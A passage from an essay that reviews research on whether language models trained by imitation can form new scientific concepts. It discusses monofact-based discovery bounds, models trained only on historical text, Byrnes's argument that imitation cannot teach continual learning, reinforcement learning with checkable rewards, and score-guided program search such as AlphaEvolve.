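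Denoising and selection return answers that some source already had, so they cannot yield a new concept. Neither helps when every source gets a question wrong, as is common before a breakthrough. Generalization is more promising because it produces statements that no source made. Of the three, it is also the most like analogy as Gentner describes it, in which people find a structure that two domains share and may then name it.

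The test does not cover that last step, though. A model that can answer "Who is the mother of Anna's mother?" has combined two facts but has not introduced the concept of a grandmother. To do that, it would have to notice that the combination comes up often enough to deserve a name. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out what they call "skill discovery".

### Discoveries and falsehoods

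A fictional world cannot show whether combining knowledge leads to real discoveries. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in materials science and genomics. It starts from work by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala on why language models "hallucinate", or produce plausible but false statements.

That work depends on counting monofacts, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training data. A large share of monofacts suggests that many true statements are missing from the data, just as a butterfly collector who has caught many species only once can infer that many others remain uncaught. A model whose probabilities match the world should therefore give some probability to statements it has never seen.

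Kalai and Vempala assumed that all unseen statements were equally likely to be true. Because false statements vastly outnumber true ones, nearly everything new the model produced would then be false, and no learning method could make discoveries at a useful rate. This is close to a mathematical version of the sceptic's second premise.

Uzunoglu and colleagues replaced the assumption because science has structure, and known results make some untested statements much more plausible than others. They call the plausible but unsettled statements the frontier. Suppose that each has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true, given the training data. If $\gamma$ is the average probability for the frontier statements that a model produces, weighted by how often it produces each one, then

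$$\frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected falsehoods on the frontier}}=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.5$ the model makes one discovery for each false statement, and at $\gamma = 0.1$ it makes one for every nine false statements. A model that keeps to nearly certain statements gets a better ratio but makes only small advances.

The share of monofacts, $\hat\mu$, also limits how much the model can discover. It is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training documents. If the model's probabilities match the world and the training set is large, the expected share of discoveries in its output is at most about $\beta\hat\mu$. With $\hat\mu = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, that limit is about 5% of its statements.

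In the experiments, models learned to write chemical formulas for materials with given properties, or to propose changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. Uzunoglu and colleagues counted an output as a discovery only if it exactly matched an answer in a test set from after the model's knowledge cut-off. They varied the share of monofacts in the training data, and models trained on more monofacts made more discoveries. This held for two families of models, and variety in the training data did not fully explain it. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models' probabilities less accurate.

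The second premise is therefore false if it means that an imitator can never produce a truth missing from its sources. But the theory assumes a fixed set of possible statements, and the experiments tested for new formulas and sequences in a familiar notation. A new concept changes which statements people can make, so the theory doesn't cover it. The ratio of discoveries to falsehoods also matters more in conceptual alignment research than in chemistry, because experiments weed out fewer of the falsehoods.

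### What next-token training misses

Models may sometimes fail to be original because they learn one token at a time. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed small tasks that capture part of what open-ended creative work requires. In some, the model must find new connections in an abstract network of facts, as people do when drawing analogies. In others, it must construct new patterns that obey rules, as people do when designing proteins or writing mathematics problems. Each task has many right answers, so the researchers could check whether a model's answers were valid, varied and original.

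Such tasks require a plan that never appears in the finished text. To write a pun, for example, a person first finds a word with two meanings and then writes a sentence that leads up to it. During next-token training, a model predicts that word after seeing all the words that lead up to it. It can learn to complete puns from these clues without learning how to think of one. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that next-token learning is short-sighted and memorises too much.

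Two other methods gave more diverse and original results. In teacherless training, the model must predict several tokens ahead without seeing the correct ones in between. Diffusion models refine a whole passage together instead of writing it from left to right. Both methods still train a model to reproduce examples, so they are also forms of imitation. The limit Nagarajan and colleagues found therefore seems specific to next-token training.

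Researchers also changed how a model introduces randomness. The usual method is to raise the temperature, which makes each word choice more random and can make the text incoherent. Adding random noise to the input instead worked about as well, and sometimes better. When the randomness comes from the input, a model can settle on an unusual plan at the start and carry it out consistently.

The tasks are much simpler than research, and their designers fixed the rules in advance. The tasks test what Boden calls combinational and exploratory creativity, but a model that got a perfect score might still be unable to change the rules.

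### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Good predictions do not always require the concept that explains them. Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets accurately in the early seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained those paths with a force between any two masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, at a distance $r$:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $G$ is a constant. Newton's law has the required reach because it also covers tides and falling apples. Someone who only wants to predict a planet's next position can do well with Kepler's description.

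Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which of these a model had learned. They trained the model on simulated planetary orbits that obeyed Newton's law. They then gave it a little data from a new task and observed how it filled in the rest, a method they call an inductive bias probe. Many rules fit a small amount of data, so the rule the model applies shows what it has learned. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should tend towards the correct forces.

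The Chinese journalist 张 (2026) writes in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that the model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system. Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in models of the board game Othello, which tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next. Different arrangements of the board can allow the same moves, so a model can ignore the differences and still predict a legal move. Models that did better on the probe were also easier to adapt to new tasks that depended on the same underlying structure.

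This is the best experimental evidence here for a limit on imitation, because the data contained a regularity that a new concept could have captured. Next-token training did not require the concept, and the model did not form it. Comparing the model with Newton is somewhat unfair, because Newton knew about falling bodies on Earth as well as orbits and was looking for an explanation of both. The language model that identified Paris from a set of distances had an easier task than Newton or this model, since it only had to recognise which known city fit.

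In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are structurally limited. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction derives consequences from premises, induction finds general patterns in many cases, and abduction proposes a new hypothesis to explain an observation. Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by induction, and he could not have deduced its axioms because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed abduction and that language models lack it, although a model given Einstein's assumptions might well manage the rest of the derivation. He proposes training on physically consistent simulations of the world, to give a model something like the sensory experience Einstein started from.

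The first part of this argument is persuasive, but it does not show that language models cannot do abduction. Their training text contains many examples of people proposing explanations, including bad ones and the reasons others rejected them. A model could learn to propose explanations too, and experiments would be needed to find out whether they are any good.

### Models trained on old text

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Several groups were working on similar projects in 2026.

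Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tested it on the discoveries that led to modern physics. Hla's prompts described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. For general relativity, they included the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to the theory. According to 张, the model once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it failed most of the time, usually repeating the phrasing of old physics texts without working out how the phenomena were related.

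One apt phrase among many failures is weak evidence of discovery. Hla chose the observations knowing what they would lead to, and the elevator supplied much of the idea that physicists had lacked. The training also ended with reinforcement learning aimed at discovery, so even a success would not have been clear evidence for pure imitation.

The most serious technical problem is leakage, in which information from after the cut-off date gets into the training data. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction to an old one. According to the documentation for one of Hla's models, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model's training data included some text from after 1900. Hla trained a stricter version from a new base model and filtered its physics texts for anachronisms.

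In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They screened each document with a program that checked for word sequences typical of later periods, but some later material got through. An earlier version of the model named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The researchers also used current AI models to help train talkie to hold conversations, which may have introduced other modern influences.

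Researchers can also measure leakage after training. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test with 2,344 dated historical events. A model that can answer questions about events after its cut-off has probably seen later text. Failure to answer suggests otherwise only if the model can recall events from before the cut-off, since a weak model may know nothing about either period. The researchers also measured how probable the model rated a description of each event. These probabilities began to fall around the cut-off date and were lower overall for later events, as expected if the model had not read about them.

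Levine and colleagues have proposed testing whether their model can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's theoretical computing machine of 1936, but they had published no results when they introduced the model. They did test whether it could learn to program in Python, which appeared about 60 years after its cut-off. They showed the model a few example programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. All its correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, the model was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse operations.

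Leakage can make a model look more inventive than it is, so it does not explain these failures, but the models' small size and poor data might. Levine and colleagues found that training on conventional machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie learned from less than a fiftieth as many tokens as Llama 3. A modern model of that size, trained on the same amount of text, probably would not discover general relativity either.

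Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Hassabis's 1911 cut-off would leave less text. Developers may never be able to run this test on a pure imitator as capable as today's leading models, because people had not written enough by 1911.

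## Whether a trained model can keep building on its own new concepts

Einstein needed eight years to turn his principle about free fall into general relativity, partly because he had to learn a kind of geometry that was new to him. Developers adjust a language model's parameters during training but normally freeze them before release, so the model doesn't learn in this way while it works on a research project. Even if it produces a new concept, it may be unable to absorb and build on that concept.

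### Byrnes's argument

Continual learning is learning that goes on as a system gains experience. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a model cannot pick up this ability by imitating someone who has it.

Byrnes's main example is the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games. It began with random weights and had no expert to copy, but its play improved as an update rule kept changing the weights. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict the moves of such a program as it learns *Breakout* over a million steps, then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. The original program would keep improving, but he thinks the transformer would not, and that even after ten million more moves it would not play much better than the program had during those million steps.

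The argument has three premises:

1. Open-ended learning works by changing a system's weights again and again, so that new knowledge builds on earlier knowledge.
2. After imitation training, a transformer's weights stay fixed. To imitate a learner, it has to reproduce the effect of those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads and writes.
3. No practical transformer can do this for millions of changes.

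If so, a transformer can copy what a learner knows at one moment but not how the learner would go on to learn more. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. He doubts it can imitate the month of study in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has written about.

The chess models that outplayed their sources are compatible with this argument, because playing more games would not have made them any stronger.

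The dispute is over the third premise. Byrnes concedes that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could discover the deep Q-network's learning rule and run it. He also accepts that a transformer can imitate a few weight updates, so it might match what people learn in a minute, but he doubts it can match what they learn over years.

The design of transformers gives some support to that doubt. A transformer processes each token through a series of layers, and information passes only from lower layers to higher ones. What layer 7 computes at token 12 can reach layer 8 at token 72, but not layer 4. A network with 100 layers can therefore perform only about 100 steps that each depend on the last before it writes anything, however long its input is.

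Byrnes thinks people have to learn some subjects in order. For example, nobody can understand eigenvectors without first knowing something about matrices. He imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can consult while it works. He predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books, because almost every sentence in them would relate one unfamiliar concept to another.

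Byrnes has made a similar point about people, using a thought experiment in which a series of capable adults from a century before linear algebra existed try to invent it. Each works for an hour, then leaves notes for a replacement who has never seen any of it. Byrnes thinks they would never succeed, however good the notes were, because each newcomer would need more than an hour to absorb the ideas before adding to them.

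This comparison depends heavily on the one-hour limit. Scientists also retire and leave successors to learn from what they wrote, and people did invent linear algebra that way. This works if newcomers can absorb the notes with time left for their own work. For a language model, success depends on how many unfamiliar concepts it can absorb from its context window, and how many of them build on one another. A page or two of explanation is enough for someone who knows machine learning to grasp the contrast between an honest reporter and one that imitates human beliefs. A model could probably use an alignment concept like that without any change to its weights. A new field with dozens of concepts, each defined in terms of the others, would be much harder to absorb.

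### Learning in the context window

One commenter objected that writing removes the limit on depth. A model can write down what its higher layers compute, and its lower layers can then process that text. If a network with 100 layers writes 10,000 tokens, it can perform up to a million sequential steps. The commenter admitted that current models are bad at learning this way, but thought reinforcement learning could teach them to write explanations that their own lower layers can use.

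Byrnes answered that a model's notes are just more pages of the textbook, and that the model has to make sense of all of them afresh at every token. This is too strong if it means that writing cannot add depth, since someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper needs to understand only one line at a time. It is less clear that a person or model can break the understanding of a new concept into such steps. Each token also carries little information, at most 15 bits if the model chooses among 32,000 tokens. The limit on depth makes Byrnes's prediction plausible but does not prove it.

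Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much current systems learn from experience without weight updates. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure names and formats, and halfway through, the names change. Each system also attempts every question from a fresh start. If $\bar r_{\text{exp}}$ is its average score with experience, $\bar r_{\text{fresh}}$ its average without, and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible score, the gain is

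$$g=\frac{\bar r_{\text{exp}}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

A system that scores 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with experience, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%, because it gained 0.15 of the 0.60 it was missing. The best result across six kinds of task was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in the context window. Systems often held on to early mistakes despite feedback. On a task about disease outbreaks, the systems learned almost nothing, although experts had judged the underlying pattern learnable.

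Models can therefore learn from context, but they do it poorly even when they only have to pick up unfamiliar facts and conventions. A new concept that changes how to think about a problem should be harder to learn.

### Copying the process of learning

If text rarely shows learning as it happens, developers could train a model on records that show it. Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind tried this in 2022 and called it "algorithm distillation". They recorded reinforcement learning agents as they improved and trained a transformer to predict the agents' actions from their histories. The transformer then improved at related tasks while its weights stayed fixed, which looks like a direct counterexample to Byrnes's claim.

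Critics replied that the training and test tasks were so simple and so similar that the model could have learned the possible solutions and then only had to work out which one applied. Byrnes compares the model to someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game, then beats the same opponent in two. The watcher has learned how to beat that opponent but hasn't become better at learning in general.

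Later researchers used more varied tasks. In one project, they scrambled the inputs and actions of a single task so that the model could not memorise a solution, then tested it on different tasks. A commenter cited a graph from this work as evidence that the model had outperformed its teacher, but conceded after an exchange with Byrnes that the model had probably been trained on later, better play that the graph did not show. Another system, OmniRL, learned from randomly generated decision problems and improved with practice on unfamiliar ones, but it did not surpass good conventional learning programs. In a much smaller experiment, another commenter trained a network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and it kept learning up to round 100.

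Imitation can apparently transfer a simple learning rule. None of these systems kept improving until it far exceeded everything in its training data, which Byrnes says an imitator cannot do.

Cole Wyeth thinks Byrnes's real complaint is that current imitation methods are not good enough. In Wyeth's view, a better imitator could copy both what people know and how they learn. Since Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator would succeed, the two disagree about what is practical.

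Next-token training gives some support to Wyeth's view, because knowing how people come to understand things helps a model predict the last pages of a student's diary from the first. But learning the subject itself is an easier way to make that prediction. Byrnes expects that a model trained on the diaries of a thousand category theory students would learn category theory and the usual misconceptions about it, but not how to make sense of a new subject. The model trained on planetary orbits took a similar shortcut. Diaries about many unrelated subjects would make the shortcut less useful, though few people record their learning in such detail.

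### Notes and shared memory

Developers already give agents files to keep notes in for later sessions or for other agents. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience from one machine-learning problem helps with the next. Five agents worked through series of three to five related problems, with 30 minutes for each problem by default. In one condition, an agent kept its files and conversation history between problems. In the other, it started each problem from scratch.

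Agents with a history led those without one by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the end. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished substantially better with its history, by 7.6 points, while the two strongest agents finished slightly worse. Most of the benefit came from reaching a first working solution sooner or starting with a better one. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for both, no agent had an advantage from its history.

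The researchers also had agents write "insight cards" that recorded a claim, the evidence for it, and when it might fail. Some agents received cards from related problems, and others cards from an unrelated series. For three of the four models tested, relevant cards led to better first solutions but did not reliably improve the final ones. In some cases, a very specific card led an agent to keep using an inferior method.

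Sorting an agent's saved notes by task helps. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired code and saved instructions that passed a test. When it retrieved only the instructions for the same kind of task, its average performance was 0.055 higher than that of an agent that never updated its memory. When it used one memory for all tasks, it did slightly worse than that agent.

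Notes save agents from repeating groundwork, which is useful but much less than building one new concept on another. These experiments lasted hours at most and rewarded better predictions or working code, so they don't show what notes could do for conceptual work over several months.

### Training on the model's own findings

If knowledge has to be in the weights, the obvious remedy is to add it through further training. Wyeth agrees with Byrnes that the context window alone will probably not be enough, but would weakly bet that occasionally fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning will be. Byrnes says this would count as real continual learning, because ordinary training code would be changing the weights, so its success would not refute his claim about imitation. He also doubts that it would work in a closed system of language models.

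One obstacle is "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article by the news site Transformer, describes several partial remedies. Developers can mix old data with new, or train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, while leaving the original ones alone. Google's Titans design adds a small memory network that updates itself when it receives surprising input, and its Nested Learning method changes some weights quickly and others slowly. Google's Nested Learning model had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said the method probably just reduces forgetting a little. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a network that immediately turns a document into an adapter, without the usual fine-tuning.

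An Anthropic researcher predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but research published that autumn still treated it as unsolved. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) says current agents cannot reliably improve over long deployments and keep repeating the same errors. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tests agents with frozen weights on a long series of office tasks, calls continual learning a key challenge. Some companies do update deployed models frequently. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has retrained its coding model on data from users' sessions as often as every five hours, but users and working programs supply the feedback.

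A model that trains on its own ideas also needs a way to tell the good ones from the bad, or it will train itself to repeat its errors. When a commenter offered a recent mathematical system as evidence that this kind of training could succeed, Byrnes pointed out that the system relied on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Conceptual alignment research has no comparable way to check ideas automatically.

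Even if no single model can keep building on its own new concepts, a series of models can, though more slowly. Developers release new models every few months, and they can include the previous model's best results in the next one's training data, as long as someone chooses those results well. Byrnes's argument would then limit how far models can get between training runs, which is less restrictive than a permanent limit.

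### A background search for new ideas

The essayist Gwern suggests in *LLM Daydreaming* that, besides continual learning, models lack the background thinking people do when they are not concentrating on a task, which sometimes gives them ideas unprompted. Language models normally work only when someone prompts them.

Gwern proposes a background loop in which a program picks two concepts at random from a store of facts and notes, and a model looks for an analogy, a contradiction or a research question that connects them. A second model scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds good results to the store, where they can become part of later pairs. In a store of 10,000 concepts, each addition creates 10,000 new pairs, so the process need not run out of material.

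Nearly all pairs yield nothing useful, which makes the search expensive. Gwern guesses that it could cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, and that few customers would pay for it. Developers might pay, because they could train cheaper models on the discoveries. One small working version, documented in *Daydream // Residue* (2026), produces nothing on most runs.

The loop is a form of blind variation and selective retention, so it depends on the second model's judgement. Gwern expects judging an idea to be easier than having one, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. That seems right for puns but is much less certain for arguments about scheming. If the discoveries stay in the store, Byrnes's objection also applies, because the model would have to understand each one again from its context window. Training the model on them would avoid this.

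### What would settle the dispute

Byrnes has described two experiments that could show he is wrong. One is a stricter test of algorithm distillation. Researchers would record a program learning a game, cut the record off well before the program reaches its best play, and train a transformer on what remains. If the frozen transformer kept improving past the cut-off and found strategies not in the record, imitation would have taught it how to learn. If it levelled off near the best play in the record, that would support Byrnes's view, especially if the transformer was large and had been trained on many different games.

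Nobody had run the other experiment, the one with linear algebra, when Byrnes proposed it. A model trained on old text would suit it. The one described in *A Language Model from 1913* could have read about matrices, which date from the nineteenth century, but it should know nothing of the quantum mechanics of the 1920s. Researchers could give one copy textbooks on quantum mechanics in its context window, train a second copy on the same books, and ask both to solve problems that go beyond them. Byrnes would be right about context windows if only the trained copy succeeded, and wrong if both did. If both failed, the model would probably be too weak for the experiment to settle the question.

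The nearest existing result is the talkie model's very limited success at learning Python. This is what Byrnes would predict, but the model was small and had only a few examples to learn from.

Byrnes relied partly on the observation that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frames. That observation has become less secure since March. In August, Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* quoted the Oxford mathematician James Maynard on a result by Anthropic's Claude about the distribution of prime numbers. Maynard said the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. To contradict Byrnes's view, a model with frozen weights would also have to build a second concept on such an idea, and a third on the second, without people explaining the steps in between.

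## What reinforcement learning and search add to imitation

Byrnes's objection applies to models that learn only by imitation. The Atari program in his main example improved because the game gave it a score. Developers now train language models on scores too, and some systems use scores to decide which of a model's ideas to keep. Both practices count against the sceptical argument's first premise, that today's models are imitators, but how much depends on what the scores add to what a model has already learned from people.

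### Training on answers that a program can check

The training starts with a pretrained model and a collection of problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. In coding, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, often 8 or 16, and the program gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

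The next step compares each answer with the rest of its group. In a common method called GRPO, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, answer $i$ gets the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A tiny constant added to $\sigma_r$ prevents division by zero. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The changed model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

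Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers bases the reward only on whether the answers are right, so a strange method that reaches the right answer earns as much as the textbook method. Some developers, but not all, add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Human text still has an indirect influence, because the model can earn rewards only for answers it writes, and at first it writes what pretraining taught it to write.

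In the chess position where the most common move is a blunder, an imitator at very low temperature always plays the blunder. Reinforcement learning would favour the best move, provided the score reflected which move was better, because it rewards moves for their score rather than for how often people play them.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

A sceptic can reply that the model could already find the right answers and now just finds them more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

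$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a $p = 0.001$ chance of success on each try, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand tries, but more tries don't help if $p = 0$. So if reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model (the model before this training) should catch up with the trained model as the number of tries $k$ grows.

The base model can even overtake the trained one. Suppose training raises the success rate on problem A from 30% to 90% but lowers it on problem B from 1% to zero:

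| | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Average, one try | Average, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems that include images. Trained models did better with a few tries, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 tries. Base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained counterparts could, and they assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

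The main reply came from ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL extended what models could solve on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model did poorly.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, later compared 20 released models, including ProRL's second version, with their base models on physics and mathematics. Where base models often ran out of tokens before answering, most of the improvement came from finishing in time. By Yang's main measure, this explained the ProRL model's entire gain on physics. Where base models already finished, training made them right more often. Problems that the base model had got wrong in all eight tries accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points of the improvement. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and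 just 3.5% of these apparent advances held up. But eight tries is few, and the base models had already learned from stronger models' solutions, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

Other work from late 2026 found both gains and losses. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that, with standard training, a model learned to solve 5.4% of problems that its base model could not solve and lost the ability to solve 6.3% that its base model could. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics and found that it usually solved fewer mathematics problems than its base model when both had 1,024 tries. On a puzzle called BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, the same training raised the share of problems solved in 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports the clearest gain, in a model that writes formal specifications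 for programs. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve 33 of 300 problems within 256 tries that it could not solve before, and could no longer solve one that it had.

Even the *AuXSpec* result does not prove that the ability was new. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each try will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove that training can increase the number of problems a model solves in a fixed number of tries by making rare but valid strategies more common, without adding any new ones.

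### When every answer fails

The GRPO formula shows why training might only help with problems the base model can already sometimes solve. If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the average and every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, demonstrated this with two simple operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Small models learned each operation almost perfectly but never saw the two combined. All three models tested failed every one of 64 tries at each of 150 problems that required both operations, and reinforcement learning did not improve two of them. Showing one of those two 100 worked examples of the combination raised its success rate to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%. The third model improved through reinforcement learning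 without such examples. It had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, which was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to begin working.

A few examples from a stronger model can provide that first success. Cai and colleagues repeatedly identified problems a model could barely solve or could not solve, gave it worked solutions to about 20 of them, and resumed reinforcement learning. On average, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 tries by 9.8 percentage points over the base model, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. This is still partly imitation, because the new methods came from the stronger model.

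Partial credit avoids that problem. Sun, Cao and colleagues created puzzles in which a model must write a program in an unfamiliar language to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The base model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 tries each, and it did not improve when trained with all-or-nothing rewards. The researchers then rewarded it for the fraction of tests each program passed, and later switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose abruptly, and it eventually solved all of them.

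This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than amplify solutions the base model already produces at a noticeable rate. But the method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit never led to a complete solution.

Two sets of experiments used categories adapted from Boden's. Sun, Cao and colleagues trained a model to simulate balls bouncing in moving containers. It learned to combine skills it had practised separately, and its success rate on some combinations rose from near zero to 60–70%. It still almost always failed on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in mathematics. For example, a model trained on polynomials that can be solved by testing a list of candidate roots was then given one that needed a clever substitution. Success rates on such "transformative" problems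 mostly stayed near zero, and fell on one type.

These problems are easier than transformation in Boden's sense, because mathematicians already know the substitution, and using it changes the solver's method but not the rules of algebra. The failures therefore seem to count against reinforcement learning. But the models had only 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and training had kept rewarding the familiar method, which doesn't push a model to switch to another.

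### Why reliability can extend reach

Making a model's existing abilities more reliable can let it complete arguments it would otherwise almost never finish. If an argument needs ten correct steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the argument about once in a thousand tries. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes it about 60% of the time. The model also begins to complete longer arguments occasionally, which gives later training new successes to reward.

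Reinforcement learning may also work mainly by improving a few choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a small model whose success rate on competition mathematics had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with training. They let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time. This raised the success rate to 18.4%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, alone raised it to 13.2%. Making the base model's own likely answers even likelier did not consistently improve its success rate.

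The base model wrote 96% of the text. But if all new ideas are made from old parts, as Simonton suggests, the difficult step is choosing which parts to use, and reinforcement learning improved those choices here. The first premise therefore wrongly describes how developers train current models. Many of these experiments fit the weaker claim that later training mostly refines what a model learned from people, but such refinement does not obviously rule out new ideas.

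### Search guided by a score

A score can also guide a search without changing the model. FunSearch, published in *Nature* in January 2024, searched for small programs this way. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from June 2025, extended the approach from single functions to whole files of code.

AlphaEvolve's users write instructions, a starting program and an evaluator (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). A language model proposes changes to the code, and the evaluator runs and scores each new version. The system saves the best versions and shows some of them to the model for further changes. It also keeps some programs for their variety, so that the search does not settle too early on one approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source successor, develops several populations of programs in parallel and can prompt a model to combine ideas from different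 programs.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve sometimes evolves programs that search for a mathematical object, rather than programs that are themselves the answer. The evaluator gives each program a fixed amount of time and scores the best object it finds.

Such searches can be cheap. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports 10 new records on Packomania, a website that tracks the best known ways of packing circles, at a total cost of $28. The system was a single Python script that called a language model once per round, kept the best program found so far, and used a separate program to verify each packing.

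This is blind variation and selective retention, except that the model's knowledge of programming makes its variations much better than random ones. Selection also lets small improvements accumulate. Suppose a solution needs ten changes, and the model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of proposing each of them in any one try. It would propose all ten together about once in $10^{20}$ tries. But if each change improves the score by itself, the system can keep the changes one at a time and needs only about a thousand tries. Partial credit helped with the robot puzzles for a similar reason.

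But this works only if the intermediate steps score better than what came before. A new framing may not improve any measurable result until someone has worked out its consequences. For general relativity, that took Einstein eight years. A search that keeps only immediate improvements could discard such an idea in the first round.

People also choose the problem and write the evaluator, so Boden's complaint that BACON's programmers supplied the important questions applies here. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) adds that AlphaEvolve has limited ability to form hypotheses without outside information. A record packing is new and useful to specialists but is not a concept. The program that found it is more likely to contain one, since models sometimes propose new search techniques that people could use on other problems.

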